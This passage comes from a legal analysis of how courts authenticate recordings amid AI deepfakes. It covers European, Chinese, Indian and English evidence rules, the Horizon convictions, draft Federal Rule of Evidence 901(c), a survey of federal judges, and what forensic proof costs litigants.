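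That would be adequate for the arithmetic, the strongest part of the system. The weaker parts are the phone's hardware, the trust list, the timestamp and the check for revoked certificates. Whatever happens to Rule 707, a judge should require evidence about those parts before telling a jury that a picture is "verified."

Rule 707 would probably not cover the picture itself, even if the phone used a neural network to sharpen it. The redrafted rule covers AI output only when the same output would count as expert testimony from a witness, and an ordinary picture of a broken door would not.

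### Technical presumptions in Europe, China and India

The European Union gives some technical proof legal weight in advance. Its eIDAS Regulation (2014) sets rules for "qualified" services, whose providers are on official lists and under government supervision. Under Article 25, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Article 35 presumes that data with a qualified seal, an organization's equivalent of a signature, is intact and has the correct origin. Article 41 presumes that a qualified timestamp gives the correct date and time and that the attached data is intact.

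A 2024 amendment added Article 45k, which covers qualified electronic ledgers. These can include blockchains, which are shared records where each block of entries contains a hash of the previous one. Courts presume that the entries in a qualified ledger are intact and in the correct order.

A C2PA credential gets these presumptions only if its signer or timestamp service meets the EU's requirements. Being on C2PA's trust list is not enough. If the wife added a new qualified timestamp to an old picture, a European court would rightly presume that the date was accurate, but it would be the date she added the timestamp, not the date she took the picture.

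China's rules distinguish more clearly between what happened before and after a file entered a technical system. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court directed the country's internet courts to accept electronic data if a party could prove it authentic through methods such as electronic signatures, trusted timestamps, hashes or blockchains. Article 16 of its 2021 rules on online litigation allows a court to find that nobody has altered data since it went on a blockchain if a technical check shows that the data matches the blockchain record. The other side can overturn that finding with sufficient contrary evidence.

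Article 18 covers data that was already false when someone put it on the chain. If the opponent offers evidence or reasons to suspect this, the court examines where the data came from and how it was created, and can require the proponent to prove that it was authentic before then. Article 17 directs courts to consider whether the proponent has ties to the blockchain platform and used them to interfere with the record. These rules would suit the wife's voice message, since her husband argues that it was a clone from the start.

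India relies on certificates instead of a presumption about a particular technology. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024, requires a certificate with any electronic record offered under it. The person in charge of the device and an expert each complete one part. The official form has fields for the record's hash and the hash algorithm used.

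The form lists SHA-256 and two older algorithms, MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. A forger could therefore create a harmless recording and a threatening one with matching hashes, have an expert certify the first, and later substitute the second. Nobody has a practical way to do this with SHA-256, so parties should use that or another modern algorithm. The forger must prepare both files in advance, so the attack would not work for replacing an existing genuine recording.

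### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required a party offering a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or the result of incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the common law presumption took its place.

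The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the person running the branch of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

Under the presumption, defendants had to produce some evidence that Horizon was unreliable, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the relevant records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of the system's data before her trial. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

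In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by branch operators, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), including Misra's, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single act in May 2024.

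A computer can work properly nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. In an invented example, 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. It is correct 99.99 percent of the time but produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 20 large shortfalls a year, about 42 percent of the large shortfalls are false. A court that presumed the software was right because it ordinarily works would overlook this problem.

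Courts could make a similar mistake with a credential. A phone maker's records might show that its cameras sign millions of genuine pictures correctly, but a forger would use the one mode that signs fakes. The maker would be the party most likely to know about earlier failures. A court that presumed the credential sound should at least require the maker's error reports and security notices before it expects the husband to identify the flaw.

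In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to focus on software-generated evidence and leave out routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. A signed photograph would be hard to classify, since the picture is routine but software generates the validator's report.

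## The draft federal rule on AI-fabricated evidence

When the voice message case first came up, the judge saw a forty percent chance that the husband had left the message and had to admit the recording anyway. Draft Rule 901(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence would reverse that result. The committee that drafts the evidence rules has worked on the problem since 2023 but has neither approved the draft nor published it for comment. The draft therefore binds no court, though a dissenting judge in the New York security camera case cited it as a model.

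### What each clause does

The draft keeps the lenient sufficiency standard for most evidence. It adds a separate procedure for disputes in which a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part."

Under the draft text in Capra (2026), *Deepfakes and Draft Rule 901(c)*, the opponent must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the court will look into a claim that an item is fake. The opponent must therefore meet the sufficiency standard, which requires evidence from which a reasonable jury could conclude that the item is probably fake. According to the accompanying note, a broad claim of "deepfake" does not meet this test, and proponents should not have to start by showing that every recording is real.

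If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Judge Furman, the committee's chair, called this higher standard the draft's key innovation. The usual ways of authenticating an item under Rule 901(b) would no longer be enough on their own. According to the note, testimony from a witness with knowledge "will not ordinarily" meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool such a witness.

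That reasoning fits the wife, who recognized a voice, much better than it would fit a friend who stood beside the husband and watched him leave the message. A clone could not have fooled the friend about whether the husband left a message, although somebody could still have altered the words afterwards. Judges should read "ordinarily" as allowing an exception for such a witness.

The draft covers items offered under Rule 902 as well as Rule 901, so even a newspaper or a certified record would need outside proof of authenticity once an opponent had made the required showing. It applies to documents, reports and signatures in addition to recordings.

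The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. Capra considered a fixed deadline of perhaps 30 days, but he expected exceptions to become the norm because people can discover signs of fakery at any time. In May 2026 the committee simplified the wording and decided not to require written notice, since a discussion at a pretrial conference could be enough. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice because they are reluctant to make defendants reveal their trial strategy. Capra replied that he had added the clause at the Department's suggestion.

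According to Brinsa, a September 2026 version adds that the rule does not apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. This exception addresses the Department's concern about AI-generated images in child exploitation cases.

### The voice message under the draft

Federal rules do not govern the couple's protective-order hearing, but states often copy them. Suppose their state has adopted the draft, and prosecutors charge the husband with making the threat. He gives notice and produces the receipt from the voice-cloning service and the phone company's records, which show no call from his number. A reasonable jury could conclude from this evidence that his wife faked the message, so the prosecutors must persuade the judge that it is genuine. They have only her testimony that she knows his voice. The judge still puts the chance that the message is genuine at forty percent and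 excludes it.

More investigation might help the prosecutors. Suppose an examiner finds that the voicemail came from the number of one of the husband's coworkers. The coworker's phone company has a record of the call, and the coworker testifies to lending the husband the phone that night. If this raises the judge's estimate to 80 percent, the judge admits the message. The husband can still show the jury the receipt. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where a judge first decides whether it is admissible and the defendant may then tell the jury that the police coerced it.

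| Husband's challenge | Judge's estimate that the message is genuine | Today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone can fake a voice" | 90% | Admitted | Admitted |
| "Anyone can fake a voice" | 40% | Admitted | Admitted |
| Phone records and receipt | 40% | Admitted | Excluded |
| Phone records and receipt | 80% | Admitted | Admitted |

The draft changes the result only when the opponent has evidence of fabrication and the judge is not persuaded that the item is genuine. The situation in the second row can arise because judges sometimes have doubts that no party has raised, as in *Mendones*. The draft applies only "if a party challenges" the item, so a judge who spots a fake that an unrepresented opponent has missed would need to use other powers.

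Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the outcomes of both the New York case and *Burnley*, the Virginia case about the phone call to an employer. He is probably right about New York, where nobody had offered evidence of fabrication and the clips would have faced only the low standard. His claim about *Burnley* is more doubtful, because Burnley declined to deny under oath that the voice was his and so might have failed to make the opening showing. The judge also relied on more than voice recognition to conclude that Burnley was the caller, and that conclusion would probably have met the higher standard.

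### How much evidence the opponent needs

Capra's September memo proposes adding to the note a list of eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication. The table below sorts the facts, as Brinsa reports them, by subject.

| Fact that could support a challenge | What it concerns | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Glitches in the audio or its synchronization | Content | Bad connection or dropped frames |
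| Unexplained edits or compression artifacts | Content | A messaging app recompressed the file |
| Missing or odd metadata | File's history | An app removed it |
| Inconsistent timestamps | File's history | Wrong clock, or data restored to a new phone |
| A derivative copy without the native file | File's history | The owner replaced the phone |
| A custody gap that allowed tampering | File's history | Most people keep no custody records |
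| Proponent's known use of generative AI tools | Outside facts | They used the tools for something else |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | Outside facts | The other evidence is wrong |

A judge should not simply count how many of these are present. If the wife sends the message to her lawyer through an app and then loses her phone, the lawyer's copy may lack metadata and show signs of compression, and the native file may be unavailable. All three facts are on the list, but none suggests that she faked the message.

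The facts about the outside world are generally more useful. The phone records contradict the wife's account, and the receipt suggests that she used a relevant tool. A receipt for a chatbot subscription would be much weaker evidence, since most people who use a chatbot have never cloned a voice. If her brother made the clone, his receipt would not show that the proponent used the tool, but a court should still consider it. The note should make clear that the listed facts are only examples.

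The list does not include an innocent person's own word, which is the evidence they are most likely to have. Furman suggested that a defendant might fairly easily shift the burden by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would have to find such evidence sufficient, and that a simple claim would not be enough. His reply does not settle whether a sworn denial would be.

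The answer could matter more than anything else in the draft. In the earlier example of 1,000 voice messages, 20 of them fake, a strict test kept out 18 fakes and 98 genuine messages. Suppose opponents have evidence of fabrication against 16 of the fakes and 50 of the genuine messages. If the court applies the strict test only to those 66, it keeps out about 14 fakes and 5 genuine messages. This tradeoff is much better because fakes make up 24 percent of the challenged messages but only 2 percent of all messages.

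Now suppose a sworn denial is enough. Everyone confronted with a fake message denies leaving it, and half of the people who left genuine messages lie under oath. The court then applies the strict test to all 20 fakes and 490 genuine messages, and excludes 18 fakes and 49 genuine messages. It catches about 4 more fakes, but loses about 44 more genuine messages.

These figures are invented, and there is a strong argument on the other side. A man whose voice has been cloned perfectly may have no evidence except his denial, and he knows better than anyone whether he said the words. One compromise would be to accept a specific sworn denial if he also submits to cross-examination about it. Federal Rule 104(d) would help criminal defendants, because testifying on a preliminary question does not expose them to cross-examination on other issues in the case.

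Shapiro raised the opposite concern, asking how an opponent could ever make the showing if generative AI produces undetectable fakes. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but pointed to other signs, such as which device an item came from and whether it was stored among genuine items.

Furman's and Shapiro's concerns apply to different cases. The showing may be too easy for someone who appears in a recording, since they can deny it, and too hard when nobody alive knows what happened. If a man produces a recording of his dead father promising him the house, his sisters cannot swear that their father never said it. They would need to find an inconsistency in the recording or get access to their brother's devices.

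### Where credentials and watermarks would help

The husband could use a watermark to make his opening showing. If a decoder finds an AI company's mark in the voicemail, and he can show that the decoder works on phone audio, a reasonable jury could easily conclude that the message is fake. A missing credential should carry almost no weight, because the vast majority of photos submitted as evidence have no provenance data, as the forensic examiner Lars Daniel writes in the Forbes article that Capra excerpts.

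Watermarks added by AI tools could cause trouble because the draft covers fabrication "in part." Suppose the wife uses an AI tool to replace the pile of laundry in her picture of the smashed door, and the tool adds a watermark. Her husband could truthfully say that generative AI fabricated part of the picture. She would then have to show that the picture is more likely than not authentic, which depends on what she claims it is. If she offers it as a picture of the broken door, the laundry should not matter, but she would be wise to offer the original instead.

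A content credential would be more useful to a proponent after the burden has shifted. Suppose the judge is 40 percent confident that the original picture of the door is genuine, and then learns that it has a valid credential from the wife's phone. The judge's confidence would rise above 50 percent if a genuine picture were more than 1.5 times as likely as a fake to have such a credential. It would rise to 87 percent if one forger in ten could get a credential by photographing a screen, as in the earlier example, and to 57 percent if half of forgers could.

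A fairly weak credential could therefore decide a close case under the draft, so it deserves careful examination. It would not stop the husband from making his opening showing, because at that stage the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could believe his evidence of fabrication and does not weigh it against the wife's evidence.

A clean result from a watermark decoder would help her very little.

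### Why the draft covers only generative AI

The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. Capra took this definition from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One committee member said he could not tell from the wording what the definition was meant to cover.

Delfino, a law professor who has sent the committee several suggestions, argued against using the broader term "artificial intelligence" (Delfino, 2025). She said, as quoted in Capra's memo, that it could lead parties to challenge genuine security footage because software had sharpened it, or an ordinary transcript because software had produced it. The committee followed her advice.

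The line between improving a picture and inventing part of it is less clear than her examples suggest. Daniel accepts adjustments to contrast and noise, but he says that when software "unblurs" a face by filling in details, the image is no longer a record of what any camera captured. Many phones now do some of this automatically. The draft leaves the judge to decide whether that counts as fabrication "in part."

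A larger problem is that the standard would depend on the forger's tools. The wife could face the higher standard if her brother made the message with a voice-cloning program, but she would face only the lower one if he spliced it together by hand from old voicemails. The fake would be just as harmful either way. The husband may not know which method the forger used, and even experts can disagree, as the two analysts of the faked school principal recording did.

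Furman asked whether the rule should cover all claims of fakery, which would also remove the need for a definition. Capra worried that this would unsettle established law, for example on authenticating social media posts. He justifies limiting the rule to AI by arguing that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect. That is generally true, but it does not help someone facing a skilled manual forgery. If the opponent has to produce real evidence of fabrication anyway, extending the rule to every kind of forged recording seems better than making the parties argue about software.

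### Rival drafts

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, wrote the main early alternative. *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (Losey, 2024) compares it with several others that the committee considered in April 2024. Under Grimm and Grossman's original version, the party opposing electronic evidence had to show that it was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The party offering it could then get it admitted only by showing that its probative value (how much it helps prove something) outweighed its prejudicial effect.

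The two requirements are hard to combine, because a recording has little probative value left to weigh once a judge has found that it is probably fake. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) keeps the balancing test but instead requires the opponent to show only that a jury could reasonably find fabrication, a standard close to the one in the committee's draft.

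Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the threatening message is genuine. The committee's draft would require the judge to treat it as authentic. The balancing test would let the judge exclude it, because a fake threat in the husband's own voice would do him enormous harm. Judges could thus demand more proof when a fake would do more damage. But the balancing test also makes rulings harder to predict, and the most damaging recordings are often the ones a victim most needs.

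Grimm and Grossman also proposed changing the standard for a system in Rule 901(b)(9), the provision on processes and systems, from accurate to "valid" and "reliable." Losey recounts that they compared an occasionally accurate system to a broken watch, which is right twice a day but useless for telling the time.

Delfino originally wanted judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. She said that studies were beginning to show that jurors cannot detect deepfakes, and that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand." Her approach would protect an innocent husband from a jury's mistake but not from the judge's, while the committee's draft gives him a second chance to make his case. Her 2025 proposal puts more emphasis on limiting the burden on litigants.

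*Deepfakes in Court* proposes a way to get some of the same protection without a new rule. Judges would hold a hearing well before trial and apply Rule 403, which already lets them exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The word "substantially" favors admission, so a judge who thought the message forty percent likely to be genuine might still have to let the jury hear it.

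### The case for no rule

Ed Cheng, the law professor who argues that trust in recordings must come from their source, thinks the existing rules can handle deepfakes. In the essay that Capra excerpts, he predicts that as fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less. They may make mistakes in the meantime, but they also overestimate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars. Courts generally handle those problems with cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions.

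Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjust, and that a general loss of trust would affect genuine and fake recordings alike. The second objection is stronger. If jurors go from believing 90 percent of all recordings to believing 50 percent, they reject more fakes, but they also reject far more genuine recordings. Cheng's comparison with eyewitnesses also partly weakens his argument, since some courts have adopted special procedures for eyewitness testimony. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in 2011 after reviewing the research on how identifications go wrong.

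Several committee members opposed a rule for more practical reasons. One said that courts have long dealt with hard-to-detect forgeries. Another noted that nobody had yet seen the problem often in federal court and that real examples would help the committee write a better rule. Jonathan Mayer, formerly the Justice Department's chief AI officer, told NBC News that his colleagues had generally found existing law sufficient but had also prepared in case that changed quickly.

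Members also disagreed about whether judges would do better than jurors. Capra argues that judges are "repeat players" who will gain experience with deepfakes. Very few judges have had such experience so far, and legal training did not help in the experiment on recognizing synthetic media. Procedure gives judges a more reliable advantage, because they can consider inadmissible material and postpone a ruling until someone has examined the phone.

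The Justice Department opposed publishing the draft, while the federal defender on the committee supported it. This may be partly because prosecutors offer many recordings and would often have to meet the higher standard. But the draft would also protect prosecutors from fabricated evidence offered by a defendant. In the minutes attached to Furman's report, one member imagined a defendant playing a fabricated video that incriminated a cooperating witness. Capra pointed out that the draft would give prosecutors more protection than they have now.

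### What 931 federal judges reported

At the committee's request, the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026, and 931 of them (45 percent) responded. Fifteen had dealt with a claim that an image, video or sound recording was a deepfake, 914 had not, and two did not answer.

Ten of the fifteen had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. The total was 24 to 28 challenges during 2024 and 2025. Nine of the thirteen district and magistrate judges in this group had seen challenges only in civil cases.

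The Center could trace only four of the cases, and none produced a ruling on whether a recording was a deepfake. In the first, the challenger's expert report was late. The second concerned a zoomed-in clip from a video the court had already admitted, and was not a deepfake dispute. The third was the Texas case in which an informant's false evidence led to an innocent person's indictment. In the fourth, the Center found no trace of the dispute in the court's records.

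The survey also asked what judges would require before investigating a claim. Of the 905 judges without experience of a challenge who answered, 745 (82 percent) would require some initial showing. The Center classified the 679 descriptions they gave by the least that each judge would accept:

| Least the judge would accept | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence, such as an affidavit or technical evidence | 283 | 42% |
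| A reason to suspect a fake, beyond speculation | 240 | 35% |
| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| More information from the proponent | 26 | 4% |
| It depends, or unsure | 77 | 11% |

More than a third of these judges would therefore investigate on the strength of a good argument, and another 160 judges would not require any showing. The draft demands evidence from which a jury could find fabrication, so in many courtrooms it would make deepfake claims harder to raise. This is easy to miss, because most of the debate concerns the higher burden on proponents. The judges who had actually faced the issue were less consistent: eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. (These include the two who skipped the opening question.)

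A majority of the judges without experience, 487 of 889, wanted the authenticity rules amended, compared with five of the fifteen with experience. Fifteen judges are too few to support much of a conclusion. If judges with experience were just as likely as the others to favor an amendment, a group of that size would include five or fewer supporters about 8 percent of the time.

The survey's main weakness is that it counted challenges, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone but include a groundless attack on a genuine recording. It also left out state courts, which hear nearly all family cases. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she thinks fabricated AI evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knows of no place for courts to record it. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

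The Justice Department has been preparing a separate survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as disability and veterans' benefits. Many people appear before these judges without a lawyer. The Department wants to know whether fake medical reports are a problem and whether the judges care how they were made.

### From "not yet" to October 2026

Losey describes the committee's response to the first round of proposals, in April 2024, as "not yet." That November the committee agreed to develop two rules, one for deepfakes and one for machine-generated evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). In 2025 it released draft Rule 707, on machine output, for public comment, but held back Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, so that it could act quickly if they became a problem. The committee returned to the subject in November 2025. Bloomberg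 Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reports that Furman suggested working with the Federal Judicial Center, which led to the survey.

By April 2026 Capra had found several reported cases with deepfake claims and made a case for publishing the draft. Publication would start a year of public comment, during which the committee could see whether deepfakes were reaching the courts. If they were not, it could withdraw the draft. At the May meeting, one member objected that the committee normally publishes a rule only when it is ready to propose it, and that people might misunderstand a proposal meant to gather information.

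The committee took no vote. It concluded that an amendment was not warranted for now and agreed to hear from technical experts and litigators in the fall. According to Furman's report, the aim is to have a finished rule ready if the committee decides it needs one. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published on August 14, listed only two evidence rules, 104 and 902.

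Capra's approach seems better to me, since publication would have kept the earlier date available without committing the committee to anything.

The fall meeting, held in Boston on October 15, opened with the panel on deepfakes. LCJ, which represents corporate and defense interests, had urged the committee in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to ask whether the two AI rules were necessary and whether they would stay workable as the technology changed. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360 reports that officials are close to shelving the AI project and attributes the difficulty to concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking, and disagreement over how to define AI.

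If the committee had approved publication in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect on December 1, 2028. The earliest realistic date is now December 1, 2029. To meet that date, the committee would have to get the draft published in August 2027 and approve a final version in spring 2028. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would then have to adopt it, and the Court would have to send it to Congress by May 1, 2029. Any further delay would probably push the date back another year.

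### Louisiana, other states and Canada

Louisiana acted sooner, but its law regulates lawyers and does not change the test for admitting evidence. Act 250, which took effect in August 2025, requires a lawyer to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated violates the law by offering it without disclosing this.

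For the wife's lawyer, reasonable diligence might mean asking how the message arrived, looking at the phone, and requesting the phone company's records. These checks could catch some fakes before a hearing is needed, without burdening the other side. But the law does not impose the same duty on people who represent themselves, as many do when they seek protective orders. A careful lawyer can also miss a convincing fake, and the court would then admit it under the ordinary rules.

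A bill introduced in the New York Assembly in 2025 would go further than the federal draft. It would exclude evidence created by AI unless independent evidence substantially supported it and the party offering it showed that the AI was reliable and accurate. This requirement suits evidence that is acknowledged to be AI-made, such as a computer reconstruction of a car crash, but it does little about deepfakes, because the person offering one insists that AI did not create it.

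California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have directed the state's Judicial Council to study AI evidence and develop any necessary rules, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An article in the federal committee's agenda book also mentions efforts in Texas. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a standard like draft Rule 901(c) for their own hearings, but the Justice Department has since opposed publishing the draft for use in courts.

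The Canadian Judicial Council chose guidance rather than new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance is non-binding and applies existing principles, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination. The Council warns judges about both fabricated evidence and false claims that genuine evidence is fabricated. It advises them to judge such claims on the other evidence, neither accepting them just because the technology exists nor dismissing them outright. In *R. v. Medow*, for example, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

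The Canadian guidance and the American draft lead to the same result on unsupported claims, but they differ when the husband has evidence to support his claim. The Canada Evidence Act requires only evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that an electronic document is what it purports to be, much like the American sufficiency standard, and the guidance does not change that. A Canadian judge could therefore admit the wife's message and then give it little weight. That is reasonable in the court that decided *Medow*, where judges sit without juries, but in a jury trial the jurors would have to decide whether the voice was the husband's or a perfect imitation.

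## Who pays, and who has the means to prove a recording real or fake

Someone has to pay to prove the wife's message real or fake, whichever standard the court applies. Paul Grimm, the retired judge who drafted one of the rival rules, told Everlaw that cloning a voice costs "five bucks." If an examiner charges $5,000 to show that the message is fake, exposing it costs a thousand times as much as making it.

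### What each kind of proof costs

Kellner (2025), in *The End of Reality*, puts a digital forensic expert's fees at a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting and several thousand for a project, with much higher fees in high-profile cases. Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, writes that an expert can cost "tens of thousands of dollars." Both could be right, because writing a report, sitting for a deposition and testifying at trial add many hours of work. Neither figure comes from a survey of actual bills, and there appear to be no published average prices for copying a phone or checking a credential.

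An expert's fee covers one dispute, but other costs arise before any dispute exists and often fall on people who will never go to court.

| Kind of proof | Cost of building the system | Cost of each dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | None | Time off work, and a lawyer's time if there is one |
| Device examination | Extraction software and training | An examiner's fee, and days without the phone |
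| Company records | Storage | A subpoena, and sometimes the cost of the search |
| Detector | Training and updating the software | A small charge for a score, but an expert's fee to defend it |
| Content credential | Secure chips, certificates and timestamp services | Free public checking, but an expert's fee to explain the result |
| Watermark | Building and running the encoder and decoder | Often a free check, plus an expert's fee if the result is in dispute |

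The more disputes a system handles, the less of its fixed yearly cost falls on each one. Suppose a police laboratory spends $120,000 a year on software and training. If it examines 400 phones a year, that comes to $300 per phone, plus the work each phone needs. A lawyer who needs one phone examined every few years can't spread the cost this way and has to hire someone at a commercial rate.

An institution pays far more to store video than to store hashes of it. If 500 police officers each record four hours of video on 220 days a year, at two gigabytes an hour, they produce 880,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping that year's video costs $17,600 a month. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one hash for each of the 440,000 hours would fit in about 14 megabytes. The department can afford to keep the hashes indefinitely, even after it deletes the video. Anyone who still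 has a copy could then prove that nobody had altered it since the department computed the hash.

Device makers pay most of the fixed cost of content credentials and pass it on to buyers. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which signs its photographs, went on sale in 2025 at $999. The owner pays nothing extra to sign a picture, and anyone can check the signature on a public site. But a credential reduces the expert's work without eliminating it. If it cut a $300-an-hour examination from fifteen hours to five, the bill would fall from $4,500 to $1,500.

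### A free objection and a $5,000 answer

The husband can say "that's a deepfake" for free. To compare the effects of different rules, take the 1,000 voice messages again, 20 of them fake. Suppose a full examination costs $5,000 and four people in ten can't afford one. As before, 90 percent of fakes and 10 percent of genuine messages fail the examination. When objecting is free, objections come from all 20 people confronted with a fake and from 490 of the 980 who really left a message, 510 in total.

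Under the first rule, courts ignore bare objections, keep the sufficiency standard, and admit all 1,000 messages. A person facing a fake can still hire an expert to persuade the jury, but only 12 of the 20 can afford one, and the other eight must rely on their own testimony.

Under the second rule, the proponent has to answer every objection with an examination, or the court excludes the message. The dissenters in the New York camera case thought the majority had moved toward such a rule. In the opinion, included in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book, Judge Singas asked what kind of expert the court would now require whenever a litigant "cries 'deepfake.'" Singas contrasted the majority's approach with *Mooney v. State* (2024), in which Maryland's highest court held that a proponent need not rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity.

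The third rule is the two-step draft of Rule 901(c), under which an opponent needs evidence of fabrication before the proponent has to meet the higher standard. As in the earlier example, opponents have such evidence against 16 of the fakes and 50 of the genuine messages. Suppose gathering that evidence costs $500, which would cover a subpoena and an hour of an examiner's time.

| Rule | Opponents pay | Proponents pay | Fakes admitted | Genuine messages excluded |
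|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts ignore bare objections | $60,000 | $0 | 20 | 0 |
| Proponents answer every objection | $0 | $1,530,000 | 1 | 225 |
| Two-step draft | $33,000 | $198,000 | 5 | 23 |

The first rule is cheap but encourages forgery, because a forger's victim has to pay for the proof and still can't keep the message out. The second encourages false objections, because a man who left a threat and denies it has a 46 percent chance of getting it excluded while paying nothing. Of the 225 excluded messages, 196 never reach an examiner because the other side can't pay. The second rule would also take up more court time, 153 days compared with 20 under the draft, if each examination led to half a day in court.

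The draft does much better on these figures, but that result depends on the opening evidence being cheap. If judges required a $5,000 expert report before looking into a challenge, four in ten victims of fakes could not provide one, and the number of fakes admitted would rise from 5 to about 11.

A lawyer whose bare objection is ignored may still repeat the claim to the jury. In *Amyda*, the Iowa abuse case, the defense's deepfake argument failed on admissibility, but the defense still told the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. A cautious prosecutor who expects that argument may hire an expert anyway. Judges can prevent some of this expense by ruling before trial on what the lawyers may argue.

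### Prosecutors and defendants

Prosecutors can usually call on a police laboratory, seize phones with a warrant, and pay experts from public funds. A federal defendant who can't afford an expert can ask the court for money. Federal law limits the expert's fee to $2,400, adjusted for inflation, unless the court certifies that the work is unusual and the circuit's chief judge approves the excess. A forensic project costing several thousand dollars could easily exceed that limit.

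Delfino told Kellner that if the government offers a video of a bank robbery and the defendant calls it a deepfake, the government should pay for the analysis because it has the burden of proof. She said whether the government pays will depend on the resources available. A defense expert also needs material to examine, even when there is money for the analysis.

In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), the wiretap case in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book, the court refused to let the defendant inspect the recording equipment but left him free to argue fabrication to the jury. Under the draft rule, he could be worse off because he would need evidence of fabrication to challenge admission, and the best evidence might be inside equipment he can't inspect.

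The court could have granted partial access by ordering the government to give a defense expert the system's logs and the earliest stored copy of one disputed call, with investigative methods kept secret. A match between the hashes and call records would probably have defeated the claim at modest cost.

Access to forensic analysis can depend on luck, as it did for Raffaela Spone, whom Pennsylvania police accused in 2021 of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. Delfino writes that Spone denied it but could not afford a forensic examination, and that a private firm offered a free one only after the case attracted press attention. Prosecutors later conceded that they could not prove the videos were fake. The free analysis helped to remove the accusation that had made Spone notorious, but a jury still convicted her of harassment in 2022 over anonymous messages.

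A defendant who finds the evidence too late may not get a hearing on it. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a man sued over his conviction, alleging that police had used generative AI to manipulate body camera footage of his arrest. The court held that he had filed some claims too late and should have brought others as a challenge to his imprisonment, so it did not test the allegation about the footage.

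### Companies, platforms and the people who deal with them

In American civil cases, each side normally pays its own lawyers and experts, win or lose. In *Crawford Fitting Co. v. J.T. Gibbons, Inc.* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the winner can recover only the ordinary witness fee for an expert, unless a statute or contract provides more. That fee is now $40 a day plus travel. A worker who spends $5,000 on an expert to prove that a recording of her manager is genuine may therefore recover little of that money even if she wins.

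The expense can decide whether she sues at all. Suppose her claim is worth $30,000 and she has a 60 percent chance of winning, so her expected recovery is $18,000. If the company's objection means she needs a $20,000 expert, the case is no longer worth bringing, even if the recording is genuine. The company might find it worth spending the same amount on its own expert to discourage similar claims. The ABA Journal reports that a speaker named Rodriguez warned at the ABA's technology conference that "everybody will have to expert up," even in ordinary employment cases.

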